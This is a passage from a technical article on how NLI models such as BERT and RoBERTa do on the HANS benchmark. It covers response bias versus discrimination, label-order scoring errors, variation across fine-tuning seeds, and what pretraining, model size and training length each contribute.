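overall accuracy = ½ + ½ · (*H* − *F*)

The model labels ½ · (*H* + *F*) of all pairs as entailment, so HEUR is twice that share minus 1. It measures how often a model answers entailment, whether or not the answers are right. A coin toss and a perfect model both score 0. In the table, BERT-base after six epochs and RoBERTa-large after one have almost the same HEUR score, 18.5 and 18.4, but their overall accuracies are 52.8% and 90.6%. Bandel and colleagues print both accuracies beside each HEUR score, so readers can easily see the difference.

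### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates discrimination, which is how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, from response bias, which is how readily they give one of the answers. Applied here, it assumes that each pair produces some amount of evidence for entailment. These amounts form two bell curves of equal width, one for entailment pairs and one for non-entailment pairs, and the model answers entailment whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

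The distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation, is called d-prime and written *d*′. The position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the centres, is *c*. With Φ⁻¹ as the probit function from the earlier comparison with image classification,

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

*c* = −½ · (Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*))

A *d*′ of 0 means the model does not distinguish between the two kinds of pair. A negative *c* means it is biased toward answering "entailment".

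After one epoch, BERT-base has *H* = 0.973 and *F* = 1 − 0.036 = 0.964, so *d*′ = 1.927 − 1.799 = 0.13. After six epochs, *H* = 0.620 and *F* = 0.565, so *d*′ = 0.306 − 0.164 = 0.14. The values below were calculated with the same formulas from the medians that Bandel and colleagues published, and do not appear in their paper.

| Model | *d*′, one epoch → six | *c*, one epoch → six |
|---|---|---|
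| BERT-tiny | 0.21 → 0.05 | −2.98 → −1.95 |
| BERT-mini | −0.12 → −0.03 | −1.71 → −0.36 |
| BERT-medium | −0.09 → 0.13 | −1.06 → −0.48 |
| BERT-base | 0.13 → 0.14 | −1.86 → −0.23 |
| BERT-large | 0.75 → 1.41 | −0.97 → −0.24 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.21 → 2.79 | −1.91 → −0.66 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3.77 → 4.09 | −0.99 → −0.61 |

On these figures, five more epochs changed BERT-base's response bias but not its discrimination. BERT-large ended with an almost identical response bias, but its discrimination nearly doubled, reaching ten times BERT-base's. The two models have similar final HEUR scores, 14.6 and 18.5, because HEUR mainly reflects the bias they share.

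The formulas also give the accuracy a model could reach with an unbiased threshold, which is Φ(*d*′/2) when the two kinds of pair are equally common. For BERT-base, this is 52.6% after one epoch and 52.8% after six. The model's actual accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.8%, so the shift in threshold accounts for nearly all of the gain.

RoBERTa-base after one epoch shows the opposite problem. Its overall accuracy of 54.6% makes it appear to have barely left the flat part of the curve, but its *d*′ of 1.21 would allow about 73% with an unbiased threshold. Strong response bias can thus hide a model's existing ability to tell the classes apart. Researchers later shifted the threshold of a 530-billion-parameter model to reduce this effect. A related worry in the debate over emergent abilities is that a hard cut-off makes gradual improvement look sudden.

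A shift in threshold alone cannot produce the rising part of the main curve. No threshold gives an accuracy above Φ(*d*′/2), so *d*′ must be at least 2 · Φ⁻¹(accuracy). From Bhargava and colleagues' scores on all of HANS, this minimum is 0.05 for BERT-medium, 0.20 for BERT-base, 1.17 for BERT-large and 1.68 for RoBERTa-large. Even without assuming the bell curves, RoBERTa-large's 80% accuracy means that it predicted entailment 60 percentage points more often on the entailment half than on the non-entailment half. For BERT-medium, the difference was only 2 points.

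With Bhargava and colleagues' second training program, BERT-base averaged 69% on HANS after four epochs, which by the same calculation requires a *d*′ of at least about 1.0. BERT-base can therefore learn to tell the halves apart, and the finding that only its bias changed is limited to Bandel and colleagues' runs on the lexical overlap part.

There are also reasons for caution about the exact values of *d*′:

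- The median for entailment pairs and the median for non-entailment pairs may come from different runs. Combining runs with different thresholds can also make discrimination look weaker. If two runs both have a *d*′ of 2 but one has *c* = −1 and the other *c* = 1, averaging their accuracies before applying the formula gives a *d*′ of only 1.28.
- Near 0% and 100%, a few pairs have a large effect. BERT-tiny's *d*′ of 0.21 after one epoch rests on roughly 15 non-entailment answers among 10,000 pairs. At exactly 0% or 100%, the formula has no finite value.
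- The two bell curves may not have the same width, and a change in threshold could then look like a change in discrimination.

Some evidence suggests that the theory fits language models reasonably well. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changes meant to affect only response bias reliably moved *c* in all 14 comparisons where no condition was saturated, but moved *d*′ in only three. The average change in *d*′ was 0.10, compared with a change of 0.01 for BERT-base.

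If a model's probabilities are available, they can be scored with AUC, the area under the curve, which needs neither a threshold nor bell curves. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen entailment pair gets a higher entailment probability than a randomly chosen non-entailment pair, so it is 50% for a model that cannot tell them apart. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, uses AUC as a check that does not depend on the model's threshold. For HANS, AUC would also avoid the choice between the top label and the sum once the scorer has settled on a single entailment score for each pair.

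### Label-order errors

A mistake in the scoring code can also produce 50%. A model returns its three probabilities in a fixed order, and the scoring program has to match each position to the right label. In a discussion reproduced in Lightrun's *label list in MNLI dataset*, a user points out that Hugging Face's Datasets library orders the labels as entailment, neutral, contradiction, while its Transformers library orders them as contradiction, entailment, neutral. A published RoBERTa-large model uses a third order, contradiction, neutral, entailment. When a user suggested correcting it, the reply in *id2label and label2id are incompatible with multi_nli dataset* was that the model had learned the labels in that order.

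Suppose a model always follows the overlap shortcut and its first output stands for entailment, but the scoring program treats that output as contradiction. Every entailment answer on HANS then counts as non-entailment. The model scores 0% on the entailment half and 100% on the non-entailment half, the reverse of its true scores, but its overall accuracy is still 50%.

The mistake can even put a perfect model on the flat part of the curve. If the scoring program swaps entailment and contradiction, the model is marked wrong on the whole entailment half. If the model labels every pair in the other half neutral, the swap does not affect those answers, so it gets that half right and again scores 50%.

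The same kind of error is usually easier to notice on MNLI itself. The model page *textattack bert base MNLI fixed* gives an accuracy of 84.44% on the mismatched set after a correction to the label order, but only 7% before it, which is so far below chance that something must be wrong. On a three-label test, however, a swap can also produce a score near chance. In *Why are some NLI models giving logits in opposite positions*, a user reports 33% on the English part of another NLI test and 99% after exchanging entailment and contradiction. A good model would score about 33% if only its neutral answers were still correct after the swap.

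Scores of exactly 0% or 100% on every part of HANS are a warning sign, since even BERT-tiny did not reach those values in Bandel and colleagues' results. Lightrun's *Issue with HANS evaluation* reproduces a 2020 report from a user who ran ALBERT and BERT through Hugging Face's official example. Both models scored exactly 0 on all three parts of the entailment half and 1 on all three parts of the non-entailment half. The maintainer blamed a header missing from a file, but a label-order error would look just the same, so the scores alone do not identify the cause.

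For tests with MNLI's three labels, a reply in *Small Doubt* recommends a Hugging Face function that reorders a dataset's labels to match a model's. HANS has only two labels, so the scorer still has to merge neutral and contradiction after getting the order right.

### What averages over parts and groups hide

Each half of HANS combines 15 templates, so two models with similar averages may fail on different sentences. On the constituent part of the non-entailment half, McCoy and colleagues' BERT averaged 16% and the tree-based model SPINN averaged 11%, but SPINN answered 20% of the sentences joined by "or" correctly, compared with 1% for BERT.

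Averages can also hide rules that help on one template and hurt on another, such as answering non-entailment whenever the premise is passive. If a model follows that rule and also answers entailment for every conjunction in the lexical overlap part, then over the two passive and two conjunction templates it answers entailment for half the entailed pairs and half the non-entailed pairs. Its *d*′ is therefore 0, although its answers are completely predictable. BERT-base after six epochs may have learned several rules like these, but guessing would also produce a low *d*′.

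As with DeBERTa-v3-base, RoBERTa-large's score on one part of HANS can give a misleading impression of its accuracy on the whole set. Bandel and colleagues write that RoBERTa-large practically "solved" the lexical overlap part, with 96%, but Bhargava and colleagues trained the model somewhat differently and it scored only 80% on all of HANS.

Scores are also hard to compare with those on other tests, where the classes may not be equal in size. Bandel and colleagues also tested models on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs with high word overlap, where the task is to decide whether the two sentences mean the same thing. The best model, ELECTRA-large, reached 56.6% accuracy, and they call PAWS a much harder task than the lexical overlap part of HANS. But only 28.2% of the PAWS pairs are paraphrases. ELECTRA-large scored 93.7% on those and 42.0% on the rest, an average of 67.9% if both classes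 count equally. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would have given a plain accuracy of 71.8%, higher than ELECTRA-large's 56.6%.

### A reporting format for HANS

The table below gives McCoy and colleagues' results for BERT, including most of what overall accuracy leaves out. The ranges give the lowest and highest accuracy among the five templates in each group.

| Part of HANS | Entailment half (range) | Non-entailment half (range) | Overall | Pairs called entailment |
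|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% (77–100%) | 16% (0–39%) | 56% | 89% |
| Subsequence | 99% (98–100%) | 4% (0–10%) | 52% | 98% |
| Constituent | 100% (99–100%) | 16% (0–50%) | 58% | 92% |

The last column makes the response bias visible, and the ranges show where an average hides large differences. A few details should accompany the table:

- Whether the scorer used the top label or added neutral and contradiction. If many entailment answers have probabilities below 50%, the results should include both methods.
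- The model's label order, along with its MNLI accuracy from the same scoring code. A label-order error will usually show up there.
- The number of epochs and the results of each run. Researchers should calculate *d*′ separately for each run before averaging, and give AUC as well if they have the probabilities.
- The raw counts for any group close to 0% or 100%, where *d*′ depends on a handful of pairs.

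## Why in-distribution accuracy barely registers the shortcut

MNLI accuracy is a poor guide to how a model does on HANS, mainly because MNLI contains so few pairs on which the overlap shortcut fails. A model can get all of those pairs wrong, or all of them right, with almost the same overall accuracy.

### Splitting MNLI into two groups

Divide the MNLI pairs into counterexamples and everything else. Let *p* be the share of counterexamples, *m* the model's accuracy on them and *a* its accuracy on the rest. Then

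MNLI accuracy = (1 − *p*) · *a* + *p* · *m*

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* reports 727 counterexamples among the 392,702 training pairs, so the proportion of counterexamples, *p*, is about 0.19%. If the matched development set has the same proportion, about 18 of its 9,815 pairs are counterexamples. A model that went from getting none of these right to getting all of them right would gain about 0.19 percentage points of accuracy.

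On HANS, such pairs make up half the test. Let *e* be accuracy on the entailment half, and suppose for now that accuracy on the non-entailment half equals *m*. Then

overall HANS accuracy = ½ · *e* + ½ · *m*

If *e* stays near 100%, the same improvement in *m* that adds 0.19 points to accuracy on MNLI raises accuracy on HANS from 50% to 100%.

The slope of the curve between two models follows from the two formulas. Writing Δ for the difference between the models, and holding *e* fixed,

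slope = ½ · Δ*m* / ((1 − *p*) · Δ*a* + *p* · Δ*m*)

The curve is flat when only *a* improves. If only *m* improves, its slope is 1/(2*p*), or about 270 HANS points per MNLI point, which looks vertical on an ordinary plot.

Real models improve in both ways at once. From BERT-base to BERT-large, the main curve rises by 18 points on HANS and 2.2 on MNLI. The HANS gain requires *m* to rise by 36 points, which adds only 0.07 points to MNLI accuracy. The other 97% of the MNLI gain must come from *a*. On this account, the MNLI and HANS gains reflect almost separate improvements, and the observed slope of about 8 depends on how much of each occurred.

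Changes in training can shift HANS accuracy substantially while barely affecting MNLI accuracy. When Bhargava and colleagues trained BERT-base with two different programs, its HANS scores differed by 15 points and its MNLI scores by only 0.3. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* shows that within a single fine-tuning run, BERT-base's MNLI accuracy levels off after about three epochs, while its HANS accuracy keeps rising until around the tenth.

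The formula explains why MNLI accuracy is insensitive to *m*, but not why *m* starts to rise where it does. The formula allows *m* to be high in a model with 70% accuracy on MNLI or zero in a model with 95%.

McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 entailment pairs with complete overlap in the MNLI training set, and 261 counterexamples. A model that switched from always answering entailment on such pairs to never doing so would get at most 261 more pairs right and 2,158 more wrong, which would lower its MNLI accuracy by about half a point. Its HANS accuracy would still be 50%. Crudely reversing the shortcut would therefore lower MNLI accuracy by more than learning to tell the two kinds of pair apart would raise it.

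### The assumption of one-for-one transfer

Setting accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS equal to *m* is an assumption. HANS sentences are short and come from templates, while MNLI's counterexamples are whatever crowdworkers wrote. MNLI also requires a model to choose between neutral and contradiction, which HANS merges. The two accuracies can therefore differ. Rajaee and colleagues found that RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base by 19 points on the non-entailment half of HANS but by only 4 on non-entailment SNLI pairs with complete overlap.

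The main conclusion holds even if the transfer is not exact. If each point of *m* moved accuracy on the non-entailment half by *k* points, the steep slope would be *k*/(2*p*). Even with *k* = 0.1, this is 27 HANS points per MNLI point, more than three times the steepest step in the main curve. The conclusion does depend on some connection between *m* and accuracy on the non-entailment half. As evidence for one, HANS accuracy falls when researchers remove the counterexamples from the training data.

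### Why one count is 727 and another 261

The two published counts of counterexamples differ by a factor of almost three, although both are counts of pairs with complete overlap but no entailment in the same training set. Neither paper explains the difference. The most likely cause is the rule for deciding when two words match. A program that splits text only at spaces leaves the full stop attached to "danced.", which then doesn't match "danced" in the middle of a premise. Capital letters and contractions cause similar problems, so a stricter rule yields fewer pairs. The labels may also matter, because the larger count covers both neutral and contradiction pairs, while McCoy and colleagues describe their 261 only as cases that contradict the heuristic.

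The two sets also differ in composition. Lexical overlap cases, in which the hypothesis words are rearranged or separated in the premise, make up about 618 of the 727 pairs (85%) and 189 of the 261 (72%). If the larger set contains the smaller, more than nine in ten of the additional pairs are lexical overlap cases. The larger set has more than three times as many of these cases, but only about one and a half times as many hypotheses copied from the premise as an unbroken run (roughly 109 compared with 72).

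For the slope, the choice of count makes little practical difference:

| Counterexamples counted | Training pairs | *p* | Expected in 9,815 development pairs | HANS points per MNLI point if only *m* improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger count | 727 | 0.19% | 18 | 270 |
| Smaller count | 261 | 0.07% | 7 | 752 |
| Smaller count, without those explained by negation | 128 | 0.03% | 3 | 1,534 |

The larger count is the one most favourable to MNLI accuracy as a warning signal, and the line is nearly vertical even then.

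### One hundred runs of the same model

If this account is right, runs of a single model should be able to get very different scores on HANS but similar scores on MNLI. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) provide a suitable test in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each, from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

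Across 100 runs, MNLI accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On HANS, accuracy was fairly stable on five of the six parts. Every run scored at least 93% on each part of the entailment half. On the non-entailment half, the runs scored between 1% and 14% on the subsequence part and between 3% and 24% on the constituent part, but their accuracy on the lexical overlap part ranged from 5% to 55%.

The table breaks that part down by type of sentence. The last column gives the single BERT run from the original HANS study.

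| Sentence type | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation | Original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 | 0% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 | 25% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 | 18% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 | 39% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 | 0% |
| All five | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 | 16% |

The original run scored below the average on every type of sentence, and about one standard deviation below it overall. Its zero on swapped subjects and objects was partly bad luck, since a run with another seed got two thirds of the same kind of pair right. But no run got more than 4% on passives, so that failure is typical of BERT-base trained this way rather than specific to one seed, which can't be determined from a single run.

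By the formula, if *m* differed by the full 50 points between the worst and best runs, MNLI accuracy would change by only 0.09 points, or about nine development pairs. MNLI accuracy actually varied by 1.2 points across runs, or about 118 pairs, so other differences between runs would easily hide the effect.

Those other differences are larger than one would expect from the similar scores. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of development pairs and disagreed on nearly 700. Most of these disagreements cancel out in the overall score. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 pairs and wrong on 526. Some of the 526 are probably mislabeled in the dataset, but others have high word overlap. In one, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud. The hypothesis swaps the two animals, and twelve of its thirteen words appear in the premise. McCoy and colleagues take such cases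 as further evidence that the models use the overlap heuristic.

"BERTs of a feather do not generalize together" attributes the variation in HANS accuracy between runs to the many settings of the weights that fit the training data about equally well. The classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples can determine which of these settings a run reaches. To reduce the variation, the paper suggests using models with stronger built-in preferences among these settings, or training data that cover more kinds of sentences.

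### Barriers between fine-tuned runs

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined how the same 100 models relate to one another. A fine-tuned BERT-base has about 110 million weights, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The loss, which measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the correct labels, gives each point a height. Training moves the model downhill on this surface, and all 100 finished models lie at low points.

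To see what lies between two models with weights *θ*_A and *θ*_B, Juneja and colleagues mixed them in different proportions:

*θ*_α = *α* · *θ*_A + (1 − *α*) · *θ*_B

They increased *α* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured the loss of each mixture on 512 MNLI validation pairs. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models are linearly connected. Otherwise there is a barrier between them. The barrier's height is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight line between the losses at the two ends.

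The first comparison covered the five best and five worst models on the lexical overlap part of the non-entailment half. Models connected well with others in the same group, but MNLI loss tended to rise along the path between a good model and a poor one. Earlier work on image classifiers had mostly found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights lie in a single basin, with no such rise in loss between them.

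Juneja and colleagues then measured the gap between every pair of the 100 models as the highest barrier on any stretch of the path between them, and grouped the models by these gaps, which produced two clusters. The larger, with 88 models, averaged 30.1% on the lexical overlap cases and 84.4% on MNLI. The smaller, with 12, averaged 9.6% and 83.9%, and none of its models scored above about 16% on the lexical overlap cases. The clusters correspond to differences in HANS scores even though the procedure used only MNLI losses.

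The 0.5-point difference in MNLI accuracy is small, but it is larger than the two-group formula can explain through *m*. A 20.5-point difference in *m* would produce a gap of only 0.04 points. The rest must come from *a*, so models in the smaller cluster also do slightly worse on ordinary pairs. Juneja and colleagues discuss whether the clusters just separate better models from worse ones. They argue against this, partly because the clusters separate more cleanly by lexical overlap accuracy than by MNLI accuracy, but they don't dismiss the connection. The half-point difference is also an average over many runs. MNLI scores vary by about 0.2 points within each cluster, so a single score, such as 84.1%, is not enough to identify a model's cluster.

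The clusters don't divide cleanly into models with the shortcut and models without it. The smaller cluster tends to do better on the constituent cases. Juneja and colleagues interpret its models as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words, and those in the larger cluster as paying attention to grammatical structure, which makes them more prone to the constituent heuristic. Even the larger cluster is wrong on 70% of the lexical overlap cases, and its scores have a standard deviation of 11 points. The published averages and spreads imply that cluster membership accounts for only about 30% of the variation in lexical overlap accuracy among the 100 runs.

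A single curve suggests that all models follow one route and the weaker ones are less far along it, but the barriers suggest that some runs with nearly the same MNLI accuracy have taken different routes. To test whether poor models only need more time, Juneja and colleagues tracked models as they were fine-tuned on another task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Models near the border between clusters moved towards the one that generalised better, but those deep inside the other cluster moved further into it.

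However, curved paths can avoid the barrier on the straight line between good and poor models. Juneja and colleagues found such paths, along which the MNLI loss stayed almost constant while the loss on the lexical overlap cases rose. Models along these paths perform differently on HANS but almost the same on MNLI, the same insensitivity that the formula shows.

The clusters may also be specific to BERT with ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa models did better on the lexical overlap cases and formed no clear clusters. With BERT, the strong clustering disappeared when Juneja and colleagues first trained the classifier alone and then the whole model. Training the classifier alone has essentially one solution, so every run starts the second stage from nearly the same place.

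### What a point on the curve represents

The curve plots accuracy on all of HANS, and non-entailment examples with lexical overlap make up one sixth of it. Accuracy on those examples has a range of 50 points across seeds, which changes overall accuracy by about 8 points, and a standard deviation of 12, which contributes about 2. Other experiments found similar spreads. Over five seeds, *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* reports a standard deviation of 3.4 points for BERT-base, between 0.6 and 1.6 for BERT-large and the two RoBERTa models, and 0.2 for BERT-base without pretraining. This pattern would make results least certain at the bend in the curve, but so few runs give only a rough estimate. Rajaee and colleagues, with three seeds, found the opposite order, with 1.7 for BERT-base and 3.4 for RoBERTa-base.

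Each accuracy figure in Bhargava and colleagues' table is the average of three runs. With a standard deviation of 2 to 3.4 points, that average has a standard error of about 1.2 to 2 points. The 18-point rise from BERT-base to BERT-large is far too large to be explained by seed variation, but the 3-point rise from BERT-medium to BERT-base could be due in large part to chance. The rise itself is therefore much more certain than the model size at which it begins.

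The original study reported HANS scores from single runs, and each is one draw from a wide distribution. The model and its training data determine in-distribution accuracy to within about a point, while HANS accuracy depends partly on the seed. The 100 runs don't show the full width of that distribution, since they all start from the same pretrained BERT. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that repeating the pretraining too would make the results vary more.

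## What pretraining, model size and longer fine-tuning contribute

Apart from their seeds, the models along the curve differ in whether they were pretrained, how much text they saw, how large they are and how long they were fine-tuned. These four factors usually change together. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* comes closest to changing them one at a time. The gains below are percentage-point differences between the average scores it reports.

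| Factor | Comparison | MNLI gain | HANS gain | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | BERT-base from random weights → pretrained BERT-base | 16.6 | 12.6 | General skill at NLI |
| Amount of text | BERT-base → RoBERTa-base | 2.9 | 11.6 | Kind of text, pretraining method, vocabulary |
| Amount of text | BERT-large → RoBERTa-large | 2.9 | 5.7 | Kind of text, pretraining method, vocabulary |
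| Model size | BERT-base → BERT-large | 1.7 | 8.9 | Updates per epoch |
| Model size | RoBERTa-base → RoBERTa-large | 1.7 | 3.0 | Updates per epoch |
| Fine-tuning length | BERT-base in earlier work → BERT-base with up to 20 epochs | 0.5 | 8.7 | Software, choice of checkpoint |

RoBERTa's extra pretraining text included news and web pages, and its designers dropped BERT's task of judging whether one passage follows another. A less obvious flaw in the size comparisons is that the researchers fine-tuned base models in batches of 32 examples and large models in batches of 16, so the large models received twice as many weight updates per epoch.

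The gains from pretraining and model size also overlap. Moving from BERT-base to RoBERTa's pretraining adds 11.6 points, and moving to the large size adds 8.9. Together these would add 20.5 points, but RoBERTa-large is only 14.6 points above BERT-base. The improvement therefore can't be split into fixed shares for pretraining and size.

### With and without pretraining

The comparison between random and pretrained weights holds the architecture and the MNLI data fixed. BERT-base without pretraining stayed at chance on HANS even though it was fine-tuned for 20 epochs, like the other models, so long training is probably not enough by itself. However, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best MNLI accuracy, which for a model without pretraining could come from early in training. The unpretrained model was also much worse at MNLI, so it may fail on HANS because it is poor at inference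 in general. The study has no BERT-large trained from random weights, so it doesn't show whether size helps without pretraining.

How much pretraining seems to contribute depends on the fine-tuning. Bhargava and colleagues measured 54.0% for BERT-base with HuggingFace's program. With that figure, BERT-base's advantage over the unpretrained model would be about 4 points instead of 12.6.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, using images. It trained ResNet-18, with and without pretraining, to tell dogs from cats in pictures where the animal's colour usually predicted its species. The network relied on colour without pretraining, but relied more on species after pretraining on ImageNet. However, ImageNet contains labelled dogs and cats, so the pretrained network had already learned to tell them apart. BERT's pretraining includes no entailment labels,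 so any help it gives on HANS must be less direct.

### Models with equal in-distribution accuracy

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of model size and pretraining text in another way. They trained each model on subsamples of MNLI or SNLI of different sizes and measured its accuracy in and out of distribution. They then interpolated between the results to compare models at the same in-distribution accuracy, even if one had needed far fewer labelled examples to reach it. They counted any remaining difference in out-of-distribution accuracy as effective robustness.

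The comparison of model sizes used five BERT models, from tiny to large. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy, but their average robustness on NLI was almost the same. The comparison of pretraining text used RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Models pretrained on more text needed fewer examples and were also more robust on average. These models differ in the amount of text but not in pretraining method, so this result is better evidence that the amount of text matters than the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa.

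The NLI average is weaker evidence about HANS because it also covers MedNLI, a set of medical sentence pairs, and whichever of MNLI and SNLI the model had not trained on. Liu and colleagues discuss only this average for model size and pretraining text, and they warn that results on individual test sets can differ from it. In one of their sentiment experiments, larger models trained on single sentences did worse on full-length film reviews.

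Matching models on accuracy also changes how many counterexamples they see. If BERT-large needs only part of MNLI to match BERT-base, it sees fewer examples where the overlap shortcut fails and has less chance to learn from them. A random tenth of MNLI, for instance, would contain about 73 of the 727 counterexamples. Every model on the main curve is trained on the full set, so BERT-large can do much better there even if size adds nothing to average robustness at equal accuracy.

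### Perplexity on probable and improbable sentences

Bandel and colleagues suspected that larger models' advantage on HANS exists before fine-tuning. They proposed that larger pretrained models are better at learning from rare kinds of text, and that this later helps them learn from MNLI's rare counterexamples.

To test the first part, they collected 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training. Three sizes of GPT-2, a text-generating model, gave each sentence a probability, which the researchers averaged. They called the top fifth probable and the bottom fifth improbable, and measured how well BERT and RoBERTa predicted the words in each group. For a sentence of *n* words, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the correct word when word *i* is hidden. The usual measure is perplexity,

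perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always predicts the right word with certainty has a perplexity of 1. The changes in the table are relative to the next smaller model in the same family.

| Model | Probable sentences | Change | Improbable sentences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 13.9 | | 75.6 | |
| BERT-mini | 5.6 | −59.7% | 31.7 | −58.0% |
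| BERT-medium | 3.2 | −42.8% | 16.0 | −49.5% |
| BERT-base | 2.5 | −21.8% | 11.2 | −30.0% |
| BERT-large | 2.4 | −4.0% | 9.5 | −15.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4 | | 14.1 | |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.2 | −8.3% | 9.4 | −33.3% |

From base to large models, perplexity falls by 15 to 33% on improbable sentences and by only 4 to 8% on probable ones. Bandel and colleagues take this as support for their proposal. The pattern is much weaker among the small models, and BERT-mini improves on BERT-tiny by about the same percentage on both kinds of sentence.

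Part of the contrast comes from measuring the gains in perplexity, which has a minimum of 1. Base models are already close to that minimum on probable sentences, so they have little left to gain. Training minimises the logarithm of perplexity, which the larger models reduce by 4.5% and 9.9% on probable sentences and by 6.8% and 15.3% on improbable ones. They still gain more on improbable sentences, but by a factor of about one and a half instead of four. Rounding adds uncertainty, since a drop from 2.5 to 2.4 could be anything from zero to 8%.

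A bigger difficulty is that perplexity and HANS accuracy improve at different points. From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, perplexity on improbable sentences falls by almost 80%, while accuracy on the lexical overlap part of HANS stays between 50% and 52% after six epochs. From BERT-base to BERT-large, perplexity falls by only 15%, but accuracy rises from 53% to 75%. If skill with rare text explains the gains, it must matter only above some level. RoBERTa-base does far better on HANS than BERT-base despite having higher perplexity on improbable sentences, but the two models tokenize text differently, so their perplexities are not directly comparable.

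MNLI's counterexamples are also rare in a different sense from the improbable sentences. "The lawyer visited the doctors" is an ordinary sentence. A counterexample is unusual because its hypothesis overlaps completely with the premise but its label isn't entailment. The experiment shows that pretrained models of different sizes differ before fine-tuning, but it doesn't connect that difference to learning from counterexamples. Bandel and colleagues call the pretrained model's role a speculation. Fine-tuning several checkpoints from one pretraining run would be a more direct test, because perplexity would vary while size stayed the same.

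### What happens during longer fine-tuning

Fine-tuning length is the easiest of the four factors to isolate, because researchers can test the same run after every epoch. BERT-base's accuracy on HANS keeps improving until about epoch 10. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* found a similar pattern in MNLI for a wider set of counterexamples, non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap. Accuracy on those pairs in the development set also stopped improving around epoch 10. In the training set, the loss on them took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero, longer than the average loss.

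The delay may occur because counterexamples are rare in the training data. With 727 complete-overlap counterexamples and 32 training pairs per update, only about one update in 17 includes one. Early on, the common pairs dominate what the model learns. Once the model fits those, they contribute little to the loss, and the pairs it still gets wrong have more influence. The study did not test this explanation, but its loss curves are consistent with it.

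Average loss on the development set rose during the later epochs, although accuracy hardly changed. A researcher who stopped training when this loss began to rise would miss much of the gain on HANS. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* concludes that in-distribution performance is not enough to decide when to stop training.

After six epochs of fine-tuning, Bandel and colleagues' BERT-base scored not far above chance on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The 2020 study's BERT-base, fine-tuned for up to 20 epochs, averaged 75.8% on the same part, 23 points higher. Longer training could account for some of that gap, but the two groups also used different software.

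Even a comparison of checkpoints within one run can mix the effects of training length and learning rate. Bandel and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily over six epochs, so it was still almost 90% of its peak at their one-epoch checkpoint. A run planned to last one epoch would have ended with a learning rate near zero. Their early checkpoints therefore came after fewer passes over the data and while training was still changing the weights in large steps.

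### Knowing a feature and preferring it

McCoy and colleagues think BERT has grammatical information that it fails to use on HANS. This is consistent with other work that recovered semantic roles (who does what to whom) from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked how much text a model needs before it relies on grammatical information over a simpler cue.

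"Learning Which Features Matter" compares twelve RoBERTa models, three each pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with the public RoBERTa-base, which saw about 30 billion. The models were fine-tuned on 20 tasks in which a linguistic rule and a rule based only on surface features both fit every training sentence. For example, every sentence with label 1 might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and also have "the" before "a". Test sentences on which the two rules disagree show which one the model has learned.

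In control tasks where only one rule fitted the training data, most models learned both surface and linguistic rules almost perfectly, except for two grammatical features that models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words handled poorly. When both rules fitted, every model except RoBERTa-base clearly favoured surface rules, and RoBERTa-base often did too. Models needed far more pretraining data to prefer linguistic features than to represent them.

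Warstadt and colleagues also replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with ones that fitted only the linguistic rule. These play the same part as counterexamples in MNLI. The more text a model had seen, the fewer it needed:

| Pretraining text | Share of such sentences at which the linguistic rule begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
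| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | About 0% |

Counterexamples make up about 0.19% of MNLI, which is within the range where models pretrained on a billion words stopped following the surface rule. This is weak evidence about MNLI, because in Warstadt and colleagues' tasks the surface rule fits all the other training sentences, whereas few MNLI pairs have complete overlap, and about one in ten of those contradicts the shortcut. Warstadt and colleagues also expect NLI to need more pretraining, because it combines grammar with meaning and knowledge of the world. Between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining, the kind of text also changes, as well as the amount.

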